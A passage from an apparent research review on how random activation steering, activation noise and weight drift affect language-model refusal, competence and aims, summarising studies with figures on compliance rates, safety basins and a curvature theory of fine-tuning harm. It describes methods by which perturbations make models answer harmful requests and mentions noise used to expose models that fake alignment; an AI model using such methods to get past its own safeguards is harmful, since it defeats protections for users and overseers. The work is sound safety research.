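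But Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations vary appreciably over 200 prompts, which doesn't measure which directions the output ignores. If each prompt supplied one activation, as in most of their definitions, the activations could vary along at most 199 directions. At least 95% of Llama's dimensions, and 90% of Qwen2.5-3B's 2,048, would then count as inert even if they affected the output. The reported percentages also don't match the paper's formula, which gives 93% to 99% for the reported counts. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the inactive directions are the ones the output ignores.

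A model can respond strongly to directions that its own activations rarely use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a task in which a model must work out the next state in a sequence. The researchers identified a 16-dimensional subspace that stores the state, then steered the model with a vector that produced the intended next state on 64.3% of new examples, even though only 5.7% to 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in that subspace.

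Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements show that random pushes do reach the output. They steered Llama and Qwen with vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, then added a random vector of the same length at right angles to the steering vector. They measured the change in the logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each next token. Depending on the trait, the random vector moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as the steering vector did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen. If the part of a random push that has no effect on the output made up 94% of its squared length in Llama and 86% in Qwen, the remaining part would have only about 24% and 37% of the push's length, and one would expect much smaller changes than these.

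Their other explanation for why random pushes leave traits intact is more convincing and fits what the geometry predicts. A steering vector raises and lowers the scores of many tokens in a consistent pattern, while the visible part of a random vector changes them diffusely, and those changes largely average out. They compare the steering vector to a steady wind and the random vector to turbulence, which may carry as much energy without changing the overall course.

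Venkatesh and Kurapath's behavioral tests are mostly consistent with this. Adding the random vectors changed the average trait score by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But in a later test of three prompt sets, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the ordinary prompts. The researchers attribute these larger differences to noisy classifiers. The classifiers may also miss real effects, since two sentiment vectors that point partly in opposite directions (cosine −0.54) produced similar scores in Llama when they should have shifted sentiment differently.

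Some random directions do have a recognizable effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared random vectors with sparse autoencoder features by steering a model with each at a matched scale. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of the random directions had no distinct effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the features. The other random directions introduced themes such as burdens or simplification, but none brought out the assistant persona as the features did. Introducing a theme into the text is also very different from changing what the model pursues. In robotics, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a random vector with the same norm as another task's activations disrupted a robot's current task but never made it complete the other one.

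### Which random direction to compare with

All of these comparisons depend on how the random changes are chosen. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so isotropic noise lies mostly along directions in which they hardly vary. If models respond less to changes along those directions, isotropic noise is too weak a baseline, and almost any direction taken from real activations will seem to have an unusually large effect.

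Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured how much the choice of random direction matters in GPT-2-small. They pushed layer 6 activations in various directions, over about two million tokens of web text, and recorded how far the next-token probabilities moved. For a fairer baseline than isotropic noise, they generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction. Pushes in these directions changed the output more than isotropic noise of the same length. Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as differences between artificial ones, so most of the extra sensitivity seems to come from the covariance.

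They also found a flaw in an earlier baseline, which pushed each activation toward a randomly generated one. This partly subtracts the original activation, so it removes information about the prompt as well as adding noise. The flaw made random directions look more disruptive than they were.

Every set of sparse autoencoder features that Lee and Heimersheim tested affected the output more than isotropic noise did. Compared with noise that had realistic covariance, a better baseline, some sets had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on how the autoencoder had been trained and how many features it used at a time.

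The exponent of 2.3 does not seem to be an artifact of this kind, because the random-difference directions in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's test also had the covariance of real activations, and their exponent was close to 2. But the exponent only compares pure directions with their mixtures, after removing differences in how sensitive the model is to each direction. Noise with a realistic covariance could therefore have an exponent of 2 and still disturb the model more than isotropic noise of the same length.

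For drift in the weights, the right baseline probably lies between isotropic noise and noise with the covariance of real activations. Independent noise in one weight matrix initially changes the activations isotropically, but later layers stretch that change in some directions and shrink it in others. None of these studies measured how closely the final change matches the covariance of real activations.

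The covariance of the noise could make a large difference to changes of persona. Noise with the same covariance as ordinary chat activations would have roughly 44% to 58% of its length in the main components of the persona space that Lu and colleagues measured, compared with 3% to 5% for isotropic noise.

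## Large random vectors that weaken refusal without aiming at it

Refusal is a good test of what large random vectors do, because it has a known direction and is easy to score. Adding these vectors to the activations weakens refusal in a small but steady share of cases. This should almost never happen if the only way to weaken refusal were to move the activations along its known direction.

### A thousand random vectors and a hundred harmful requests

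In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random vectors and added each one to the residual stream at a model's middle layer. They added the same vector at every token of the prompt and the answer, except special formatting tokens. Each vector's length was 0.75 times the average activation norm in Llama3.1-8B and 0.5 times the average in Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each vector on 100 harmful requests from ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. Without steering, the models complied with none of these requests.

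Averaged over all vectors and requests, Llama complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. The paper's summary gives a range of 1% to 13% for compliance across models and kinds of request, and the paper's first version, from September 2025, reported a higher range. General ability hardly suffered, with Llama losing less than 1% at this strength on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

A separate model judged the answers, and it counted incoherent or repetitive text as safe even if the text mentioned harmful facts. Human reviewers checked 100 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and agreed with the label on 94 of them. So the 4.6% consists mostly of usable harmful answers. But some of the other 95% may have been nonsense rather than refusals.

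Compliance depended heavily on the type of request. Llama complied with 13% of fraud requests, but only 0.1% of those in the sexual content and economic harm categories.

Individual vectors did not turn refusal off in general. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 vectors broke at least five of the 100 requests, and in Qwen 313 did. If all vectors were equally disruptive and each request failed independently, the expected counts would be about 490 and 330. Qwen's count is close to this, but Llama's is lower, which suggests that its failures were somewhat concentrated in the more disruptive vectors. A vector that broke a request in one category was usually not much more likely than average to break requests in another. These figures are compatible with a weak shared effect, but a vector that turned refusal off would break nearly all the requests.

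Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, which gave the same overall compliance rate of 4.6%. The most disruptive feature made the model comply with 35 harmful requests. Many of the most effective features represented harmless concepts, such as brand identity or verbs that express possibility.

One experiment used a single request, for a tutorial on making a bomb, and varied the strength and layer of the random vectors. When the vectors had twice the norm of the activations, 18% of them made Llama comply. For a third model, Falcon3-7B, the rate peaked at 3% at 0.75 times the activation norm, and stronger vectors made its answers incoherent. Vectors added at early and middle layers had much more effect than those added at late layers.

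### Fresh noise at every layer

Weight noise changes activations differently from token to token, while a fixed vector adds the same change at every token. Noise that varies by token imitates this variation, although real weight noise would change the activations in the same way each time the input was repeated.

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added independent Gaussian noise to the activations at every layer, drawing a new sample for each pass through the model. This noise has no consistent direction, so its projection onto any fixed direction, averaged over a hundred tokens, is only a tenth as large as for a single token. The researchers gave each model harmful instructions in 12 trials per noise level, and another model classified the answers.

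| Model | Harmful answers without noise | Highest average rate with noise | Noise per coordinate at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35% | 0.009 |

The abstract gives the largest increase as 27%, but the detailed results show about 30 percentage points for both Llama models. The noise levels are absolute, and activations differ in scale between models, so tolerating a higher noise level doesn't mean a model is more robust.

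The rate rises abruptly as noise increases. In Llama-3.1 8B, it was below 2% at a noise level of 0.007 and reached 31% at 0.0095, only about a third more noise. In Gemma-2 27B, it rose from 3% to 16% as the noise level went from 0.9 to 1.0. Activation plateaus would produce such abrupt increases.

These rates may be too high. Shahani and Scheutz chose noise ranges in which refusal changed but the text stayed readable. They also warn that their classifier may count incoherent text as harmful, though they checked answers by hand to limit this error.

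In Qwen2.5 7B they found no noise level that produced harmful answers. As the noise increased, the model went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. They suggest that the model is more robust because its developers used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. But fixed random vectors broke refusal in the same model in 3.8% of cases. Either its robustness does not extend to a vector that stays the same from token to token, or the search missed a narrow range of noise levels.

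Retraining can weaken refusal much more than this noise does. A version of Llama-3.1 8B trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers 71% of the time without any noise, compared with 1% for the original.

Shahani and Scheutz conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, remains largely intact under noise. They base this on 15 problems from a mathematics competition, on which the DeepSeek-trained Llama still set up equations and ordered its steps sensibly. But its accuracy fell when noise rose above 0.006. It solved 4 of the 15 problems without noise, and an average of 3.2 to 4.2 over five runs with noise of up to 0.006. It solved 1.8 at 0.007 and about one at 0.008 and 0.009.

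At 0.007, refusal was still almost intact in the original Llama-3.1 8B, while the retrained version had already lost more than half of its correct answers. The two models differ and the numbers are small, but the results don't support the idea that noise removes refusal without harming competence. The loss of less than 1% on MMLU may also understate the damage from fixed vectors, because a multiple-choice question needs only a one-letter answer, whereas errors accumulate over a long solution.

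Refusal may be fragile partly because developers train it late. Shahani and Scheutz trained copies of Gemma 2B on school mathematics, varying the number of examples and passes through them. The copies with more training performed better without noise, but under strong noise all of them performed in the same range. This is only one skill in one small model, but it suggests that noise can also undo late training unrelated to safety.

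### A projection too small to explain the effect

In 4,096 dimensions, adding a random vector 0.75 times as long as the activation typically shifts the activation along the refusal direction by 0.75/√4,096, or about 1.2% of its norm. Half of these vectors push toward refusal. The most favorable of 1,000 would reduce the projection onto the refusal direction by only about 4% of the norm, while the projection for harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B is about 34% of the norm.

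The push has a larger effect through the activation's length. A perpendicular push of this size makes the activation 25% longer, so when the model rescales it, all of its original components shrink. The cosine with the refusal direction falls from 0.34 to about 0.27, seven times the change from the typical projection. With a push twice the activation norm, the cosine falls to about 0.15, which fits the higher compliance on the bomb request.

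This dilution could make the model comply with borderline requests, and it may help explain why the categories differ so much. But it is nearly the same for every random vector, so it doesn't explain why one vector makes the model comply with a request and another doesn't. A cosine of 0.27 is also well above the 0.11 to 0.12 at which the same model refused most of the hazardous-knowledge questions in Epifantsev and colleagues' study. A random vector of this length would need an overlap with the refusal direction about 18 standard deviations from the mean to bring the cosine down to 0.11.

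The direct projection therefore cannot explain the results. Korznikov and colleagues propose that steering disturbs the nonlinear steps that build up a refusal in the early and middle layers, instead of suppressing a finished signal. The weak effect of steering in late layers supports this explanation. They also found that the 30 features that broke refusal on the most requests had an average cosine of only 0.027 with the refusal direction, not far above the 0.016 typical of random directions.

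### When overlap with the refusal direction does matter

An audit of meaningful steering vectors seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for nine behaviors, including sycophancy, openness and survival instinct. They compared each vector's effect on harmful answers with its cosine to the refusal direction. On plain harmful requests, this cosine explained 61% to 92% of the variance in the effect, depending on the model. The models complied more when the vector pointed away from refusal and less when it pointed toward it.

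When prompts told the model how to begin its answer, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in five models but only 2% in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B.

But when Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vectors' effect on safety shrank by only 11% to 25% on average. The cosine therefore predicts the damage well, although the component it measures causes only a minority of that damage. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on other directions that the vectors also overlap with, or that later layers may turn a change perpendicular to the refusal direction into movement along it.

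Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, trained a direction for each steering vector so that removing it from the vector restored refusal, preserved the intended effect of the steering and did not cause refusals of harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate over seven attack scenarios was 1.5% without steering and 12.5% with it. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors lowered the rate only to 10.8%, while removing the trained directions lowered it to 2.3%.

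The trained directions for different behaviors had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with each other. They overlap but are not the same, so we can't call each of them the only source of the damage. In both Qwen models that Li and Kasneci tested, attacks succeeded less often with the corrected vectors than with no steering. The corrected vectors must therefore have strengthened refusal, so the training did more than remove a harmful component.

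These audits are compatible with the results for random vectors. Meaningful vectors vary widely in how much they overlap with the refusal direction, and those that overlap more probably also overlap more with other safety-related directions. Random vectors all have almost no overlap with the refusal direction, so overlap can't explain much of the differences in their effects. The 30 harmful features that Korznikov and colleagues examined also had cosines close to zero, and they did not compare these with harmless features, so their test could not show whether overlap predicts damage.

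Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, so their results can be roughly compared. According to Li and colleagues' regression for plain requests, a vector with a typical random overlap would change the rate of harmful answers by about half a percentage point, up or down, at their standard strength. For such overlap to explain an average of 3.8%, the random vectors would have to be many times as long as the steering vectors in the audit.

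A trained direction like the one Li and Kasneci found would not explain much either, since a random vector also has only about 1.6% of its length along it. The better explanation is that later layers amplify the disturbance. Each later layer receives distorted input, and its resulting errors can have a much larger component along the refusal direction than the original push had. Measuring the projection onto the refusal direction in later layers while a random vector is active would test this.

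These results are consistent with the evidence that networks absorb small random changes, because the changes here are large. A perpendicular push of 0.75 times the activation norm turns the activation by 37 degrees. The effect also grows faster than the push. On the bomb request, pushes along sparse autoencoder features made Llama comply 0.2% of the time at 0.5 times the activation norm and 1% of the time at 0.75 times, so a 50% longer push raised compliance fivefold. If refused and answered requests lie on different plateaus, refused requests near the edge would be the first to cross and get an answer.

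### Losing a safeguard and gaining a motive

These experiments show that a random change can disable a safeguard. They don't test whether it can install a new motive, and there is good reason to expect that to be much rarer.

To refuse, a model has to recognize the request as harmful, carry that signal through the later layers and choose words that decline. If any of these steps fails, the model can fall back on answering the question, which it is already able to do. Disrupting a step can't produce a coherent shift in the same way, because the change itself would have to supply the new aim.

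If refusal requires all five of a set of independent steps, and a random push has a 1% chance of disrupting each one, refusal fails about 4.9% of the time. If a new motive requires five specific changes at once, each with a 1% chance, a random push produces it once in 10 billion tries. These numbers are invented, and real changes are not independent, but the example shows why a failure rate for refusal is a poor estimate of the chance of a new motive.

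The harmful answers also look more like the result of a weakened safeguard than of changed aims. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with the brand-identity feature, it generated a disclaimer that it wasn't really going to write a scam email, followed by the email. In other cases it presented the harmful material as fiction. These examples come from steering with a feature, not a random vector, but they still read like an assistant trying to satisfy a user.

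The asymmetry would be weaker if the model already had another motive that training held back, because removing the restraint would then be enough to release that motive. Shahani and Scheutz mention work from 2024 in which Clymer, Juang and Field added a random vector to a middle layer to detect models that only pretended to be aligned. Noise can expose a hidden aim in such a model because training has already put it there.

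A similar worry applies to ordinary chat models if the assistant persona is also a late addition that noise can remove. But the role experiments of Lu and colleagues suggest that losing the persona doesn't determine what replaces it. Random vectors did not bring out the assistant persona in *Many Are My Names*, and they barely moved average trait scores in Venkatesh and Kurapath's tests. Neither result shows what a model would pursue over a long task.

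Researchers could directly measure the outcome that matters for drift by reusing the method of Korznikov and colleagues with different questions. They would run 1,000 random vectors on the general questions that reveal emergent misalignment, discard incoherent answers, and count the vectors that produce the same new character on most of the questions. If no vector did, the true share would probably be below 0.3%. That limit would be weak, because the geometry suggests much lower odds.

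## Random noise in the weights and the region where behavior holds

Noise in the weights remains and affects every later prompt, unlike a steering vector, so experiments that perturb the weights at random are the closest available test of drift. In these experiments, a trained model's measured behavior stays almost the same under a good deal of noise, but with more noise the model fails abruptly. Researchers use the term "basin" for the region of weight space where the behavior holds.

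### The first maps of a safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) described this pattern for refusal in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They tested four chat models, all now superseded: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, and the chat versions of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each model, they drew a random direction in weight space and rescaled each layer's part of it to match the norm of that layer's weights. They added α times this direction to the weights, with α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.25, the noise in each layer has a quarter of the norm of that layer's weights.

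At each step, the model received 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. All four models refused about as reliably as before when their weights were close to the original, but further out refusal collapsed almost all at once. The basin where refusal held was wider in LLaMA2-13B than in LLaMA2-7B.

The width and depth of a basin depend on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues scored each model by its average safety over the whole range of noise, on a scale up to 100. An older Mistral model scored 74 with its default system prompt, 21 with none, and 86 with the prompt written for LLaMA2. How safe a drifted model seems could therefore vary between products that use different system prompts.

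Noise also sometimes made a model safer. Jailbreak prompts optimized against LLaMA2 and Vicuna worked less often after a slight random change to the weights, presumably because the prompts were fitted to the exact original weights.

Counting refusal phrases can overstate how often attacks succeed, because garbled text contains no refusal phrases and so counts as a success. At α = ±0.5, LLaMA2 produced only nonsense. But a separate safety classifier gave a similar basin, and by one measure of fluency the text stayed normal until α went beyond ±0.4, so garbled text doesn't explain all of the lost refusals.

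### A flat region with a sharp edge

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the method to other abilities in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410 on four benchmarks: MMLU for basic knowledge and language, GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for programming and AdvBench for safety. They added independent Gaussian noise of the same absolute size to every weight, so their noise levels are not directly comparable with Peng and colleagues' α.

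They call the resulting curve the most-case landscape, because nearly every random direction gives the same one. For all three models, the curve is flat at low noise and steep beyond that. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at its maximum up to a noise level of at least 0.001 per weight, and the scores for mathematics and basic knowledge did not change up to 0.0015. The programming score declined gradually before it collapsed. The model solved 88% of the problems without noise, 80% at 0.003, 74% at 0.004, 45% at 0.005 and none at 0.006.

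Part of this flatness comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities the model assigns to correct text, the curve was smooth, with no flat bottom. Noise shifts the probabilities from the start, but the score changes only once a shift is large enough to change the outcome. Chen and colleagues think this also explains why Peng and colleagues saw knowledge decline gradually on three MMLU subjects, with no basin.

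Scoring is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues asked nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, always taking the most probable token so that only the noise could change the answer. The noise changed the wording from copy to copy, but all nine refused.

Benchmark scores are therefore a poor early warning of drift, because a model can move most of the way to the edge of the region where its behavior holds while its scores hardly change. Many small random steps add up like one large step, with a size that grows with the square root of the number of steps. A drift of 0.00001 per weight per step would reach 0.003 after 90,000 steps, a level at which Qwen still solves 80% of the programming problems. It would reach 0.006, where Qwen solves none, after 360,000 steps. Tracking the model's probabilities on a fixed set of texts would reveal the movement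 much earlier.

### How many directions are safe

A space with billions of dimensions has too many directions to test them all, but a random sample puts a statistical limit on the share that degrade a model's behavior. Chen and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson method, which turns the number of successes in a sample into a confidence interval for the true rate. They report with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's AdvBench score intact at a noise scale of 0.01, and at least 65% do at 0.02.

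The criterion is strict because any drop in the score disqualifies a direction. A direction among the remaining 10% may have reduced the model's refusals by only one.

The noise scale in this result is less certain than the percentage. A scale of 0.01 is well above the level at which the same model could no longer solve any programming problems. The model might still refuse at 0.01, but the description of the test includes noise only up to 0.003. The paper also gives the noise scale for a related safety result as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. The value of 0.003 fits best with the other figures. In a model with about seven billion weights, it corresponds to a total distance of 0.003 × √(7 billion), or 251, which is the size Chen and colleagues give for the basin.

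A limit of this kind is weak evidence against a change of motive, even if the scale is right. If one direction in a thousand gave the model a new goal, over 90% of directions would still leave its refusals intact.

### Larger models tolerate more noise

Chen and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with half a billion weights, has no clear basin, and its scores decline smoothly as soon as noise is added. The basin of the 32-billion-weight model is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model. In a separate experiment with a network of 127 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, the basin widened during training.

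Developers can also widen this region deliberately. When Chen and colleagues trained that small network with fresh noise in its weights at every step, it became much more robust to such noise. At a noise level of 0.035, its loss rose from 3.11 to 3.52, while a normally trained network's loss rose from 3.05 to 7.41.

A wider basin leaves more room for drift to change a model's aims before the model breaks, but the gain along any single direction is small. The 32-billion-parameter model tolerates about twice as much noise per weight as the 7-billion-parameter model and has about 4.6 times as many weights, so it tolerates roughly four times the total distance. Movement along one fixed direction depends only on the noise per weight, so it doubles.

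Chen and colleagues also cite theoretical work on very wide networks, in which the weight change needed to learn a new task shrinks as the network grows. If large models tolerate more noise and also need less movement to change their behavior, random drift is more likely to change it than in small models. But the theory describes idealized networks, and the gap that drift would have to close is large.

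### Whether refusal or competence fails first

The relative size of the basins matters more for drift than their absolute size. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin is about as large as the basin for basic knowledge, while the programming basin is smaller. As the noise grows, these models first lose their ability to program, then lose refusal and basic competence at about the same point. Random noise is therefore unlikely to produce a version of either model that is still capable but no longer refuses.

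In the Mistral model, the safety basin is clearly smaller than the basin for basic competence, so at some noise levels the model is still competent but has lost its refusals. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in three models that process images as well as text. In all three, the ability to read text in images had the widest basin, while safety and complex reasoning had narrower ones.

The usual scoring of AdvBench could partly explain why the safety basin matches the basin for basic language in Llama and Qwen. If an answer without a refusal phrase counts as unsafe, a model that can no longer write sentences also scores as unsafe, so the safety basin cannot extend beyond the basic one. This scoring can't explain why Mistral's safety basin is smaller than its basic one, which makes the Mistral result more informative.

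The older LLaMA2-7B-chat also has such a band, at least in one direction. Peng and colleagues printed its answers to a simple word problem and to a request for a tutorial on computer viruses, at five points along a single random direction:

| α | Word problem about a company's spending | Request for a virus tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Garbled text | Garbled text |
| −0.25 | Correct answer | Complies |
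| 0 (original model) | Correct answer | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Claims that the question is unclear | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Garbled text | Garbled text |

At the same distance from the original weights, noise of one sign removed the refusal and left the arithmetic intact, while noise of the opposite sign broke the arithmetic and left the refusal intact. Noise therefore doesn't always ruin refusal and competence together, but we can't estimate how common either outcome is from two prompts and one direction.

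The tutorial advises the reader to start by identifying the needs of the person or organization they want to help. The model still writes like a helpful assistant, and nothing in the answer suggests an intent to infect anyone's computer.

### What accumulated drift would do in each case

A drifting model can lose its refusals before its competence, and it can spend much longer in the band between those two noise levels than the width of the band suggests. This is because the distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose a model loses its refusals at half the noise level at which it loses its competence. It reaches the first level after a quarter of the steps it needs to reach the second, so it would have no refusals for three quarters of the steps before it loses its competence. If it loses both at the same noise level, there is no such period.

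A refusal benchmark would detect the change in a model in this band, because its refusal score would fall while its other scores would not. The benchmark would not detect several changes that matter more to the question of motives. A model that had acquired a new goal but still declined to explain how to build a bomb would get a perfect score. So would a model that refused because it had come to dislike its user, or because refusing was a good way to avoid attention.

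The four benchmarks used by Chen and colleagues measure knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal. A coherent shift in a model's aims could leave all four scores unchanged, so a flat most-case landscape is evidence that noise does little to these abilities, but only indirect evidence that it leaves aims unchanged. A new aim would probably require reorganizing the network, and noise too weak to change any of the benchmark scores is unlikely to do that.

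### The worst direction and three kinds of training

Besides testing random directions, Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the most harmful one, maximizing the loss while keeping the change to the weights the same length as the random noise. The result, which they call the worst-case landscape, has no flat region around the original weights. In every model, all four abilities had collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

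Such a direction doesn't make drift especially dangerous, because random noise has almost no projection onto any single direction. The search also looked for damage, so it found a way to break the model rather than redirect it.

Training lies between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's weights before and after further training, rescaled it to the length of the random noise, and measured the scores along that line for three kinds of training:

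| Kind of training | What the model learned from | Scores along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Data similar to its original training, in an official later version | Much like a random direction |
| Normal | Alpaca, a general set of instructions that differs from the original data | Narrower and sharper basins |
| Adversarial | Ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers | Safety collapses quickly, other abilities remain |

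The adversarial case shows most clearly that a model can lose its safeguard and keep its competence. The same happened to a lesser degree along the gradient for insecure code, the training data that first revealed emergent misalignment. The safety basin was much narrower in that direction than in the direction for secure code, while the basin for general knowledge was equally wide in both. This test also used AdvBench, so it measured refusal, not hostility.

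### How short a purposeful change can be

Distances in weight space give the best available estimate of how little random drift moves a model toward any particular target. Chen and colleagues measured how far Qwen2.5-7B lies from several related versions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight moves the model a total of about 251, but typically only about 0.003 along any direction fixed in advance. The last column of the table divides each measured distance by 0.003 to show how many standard deviations the noise would have to move the model along the line to that version to cover the distance.

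| Compared with the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Official later version (benign training) | 152 | 51,000 |
| Base model, before chat training | 26 | 8,700 |
| Training on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 1,000 |
| Training on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 83 |
| Training on AdvBench | 0.071 | 24 |

The base model (second row) has no settled assistant character and no habit of refusing, yet its distance from the chat model is only a tenth of the distance that tolerable noise moves the chat model's weights. For the chat model to drift back to the base model along the straight line between them, the noise would have to be about 26 per weight, more than 4,000 times the level at which the chat model can no longer program.

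Even the shortest distance in the table, 0.071, is too far for random noise to cover without destroying the model's programming ability. Noise that typically moves the weights that far along a fixed direction would be about 12 times as strong as the noise that reduces the programming score to zero. Chen and colleagues do not report separately how the model behaved in the run that moved 0.071, so that run may have changed the model very little, and the weights might have to move farther before the model really stops refusing.

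Some of these gaps are probably smaller than they look. Some of the movement in a trained update does nothing for the new behavior, and the behavior may appear before the weights have moved the full distance. Many directions may also have the same effect. Noise of 0.003 per weight moves the weights a distance of 0.071 within any group of about 560 perpendicular directions, a tiny fraction of the seven billion available. That movement is in a random direction within the group, so it helps drift only if almost any mixture of the 560 produces the same behavior. This is plausible for breaking a safeguard, which can fail in many ways, but much less plausible for creating a specific new aim.

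Competent models also exist outside the basin. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized for math, is 1,821 away from Qwen2.5-7B, about seven times the distance at which random noise starts to do damage (251). A reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 359 away from it, which is also beyond that threshold, although Chen and colleagues describe all common kinds of further training as staying within the basin. Training can reach these models because it corrects every step, whereas random noise of the same length almost always produces a broken model.

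Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. Suppose that a model with random noise of scale σ in its weights passes a test with probability p. If training then moves the weights by a distance D, the noisy version of the new model passes with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 leaves a guarantee of 61%, and a move of 0.01 leaves only 2%. Every kind of training in the table moved the model further than that. The guarantee is weak because it has to allow for the worst direction, in which a move comparable to σ can do real damage even though the same model tolerates a random move of 251.

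### When harmless training curves toward harm

Training on a harmless task often weakens a model's refusals, even though the geometry so far suggests it should be safe because its direction is unrelated to them. Peng and colleagues describe harmful training as dragging a model out of its basin, but that doesn't explain why harmless data can have a similar effect. Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how a training path can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and later move along them.

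The theory starts from the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how strongly a small change of the weights alters the model's output probabilities on some set of prompts. For safety, the prompts are ones that call for a safe answer. A small change Δ lowers the model's performance on them by about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The theory then assumes three things, which together make up the Alignment Instability Condition:

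- Nearly all of the sensitivity in F lies in a small number of directions.
- The first step of training has almost no projection onto those directions.
- The gradient of the training loss changes along the path in such a way that later steps do point toward them.

The fourth-power law follows in a few lines. Let g be the gradient of the training loss at the start, and ∇g the matrix that describes how this gradient changes from place to place. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

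−t·g + ½t²·(∇g)g.

The second assumption implies that the first term contributes almost nothing to movement in the sensitive directions. The third implies that the other term contributes at least ½γt², where t is the training time and γ is the strength of the bending, weighted by sensitivity. The harm is half the square of this movement, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. The failure looks sudden because the harm is small at first and then grows quickly, though the curve is smooth.

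The law applies only to a short period early in training. It also assumes that the original model is perfectly optimized for safety, an assumption Springer and colleagues call stronger than necessary. The harm they call inevitable is inevitable only if the third assumption holds for the task. They did not measure γ for any real model because the calculation requires too much compute.

### How well the evidence supports the curvature theory

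Springer and colleagues tested the first assumption by compressing each block of weights to 4,096 dimensions and estimating F from 100 safe answers. A few directions dominated, as the theory requires. But if each answer supplied one gradient, the estimate could show at most 100 sensitive directions, however many there really were. That limit would explain the near-absence of sensitivity in the other 3,996, so only the steep decline within the 100 is meaningful.

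They also trained Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harm in the trained models' answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Full training on 100 school-math problems raised the score from 1.24 to 3.42 in the Qwen model, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in the Llama model. Training on bad medical advice raised it to 3.86 in the Qwen model and 3.65 in the Llama model.

When training changed all the weights, the amount of overlap between each update and the directions to which safety is sensitive separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. One exception was a set of seemingly harmless instructions that caused considerable harm without a distinctive overlap. When training changed only small adapters, the overlap did not clearly predict harm.

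These experiments support the idea that some directions matter more for safety than others, but they don't test the new part of the theory. The overlap compares only the start and end of training, so it cannot show that the path curved. The main experiments also did not track harm over time, so they cannot check the fourth-power prediction.

### Why random drift does not follow the same law

The bending occurs because each training step follows the slope of the same loss, measured where the previous step ended. Independent random steps are not connected in this way.

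We can work out the corresponding law for drift from the theorem that Springer and colleagues prove for random updates. For a random step of total length η in n dimensions, the expected harm is η²/(2n) times the trace of F, which is the sum of the sensitivities in all directions. If drift adds noise of size s to each weight at every step, then η² is about ns²T after T steps. The number of dimensions cancels, and the expected harm is

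½ · s² · T · trace(F).

The harm from drift therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the changes are small. Doubling the number of drift steps doubles the harm, while doubling the number of training steps multiplies it by 16 under the curvature theory.

Under this formula, a small target does not necessarily protect a model from random noise. Only the total sensitivity matters, so a few very sensitive directions are as dangerous as many mildly sensitive ones with the same total. The same reasoning applies to competence, with a different matrix F, so whether behavior or competence fails first depends on how their total sensitivities compare. This could explain why the basins match in some models and differ in Mistral, but the formula holds only for small changes, and the edge of a basin may lie beyond that range.

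The formula counts any departure from the model's original safe answers as harm, so it gives the same value whether the model has started to comply, refuses in a different style or produces incoherent text.

### Whether the weights contain a separate safety subspace

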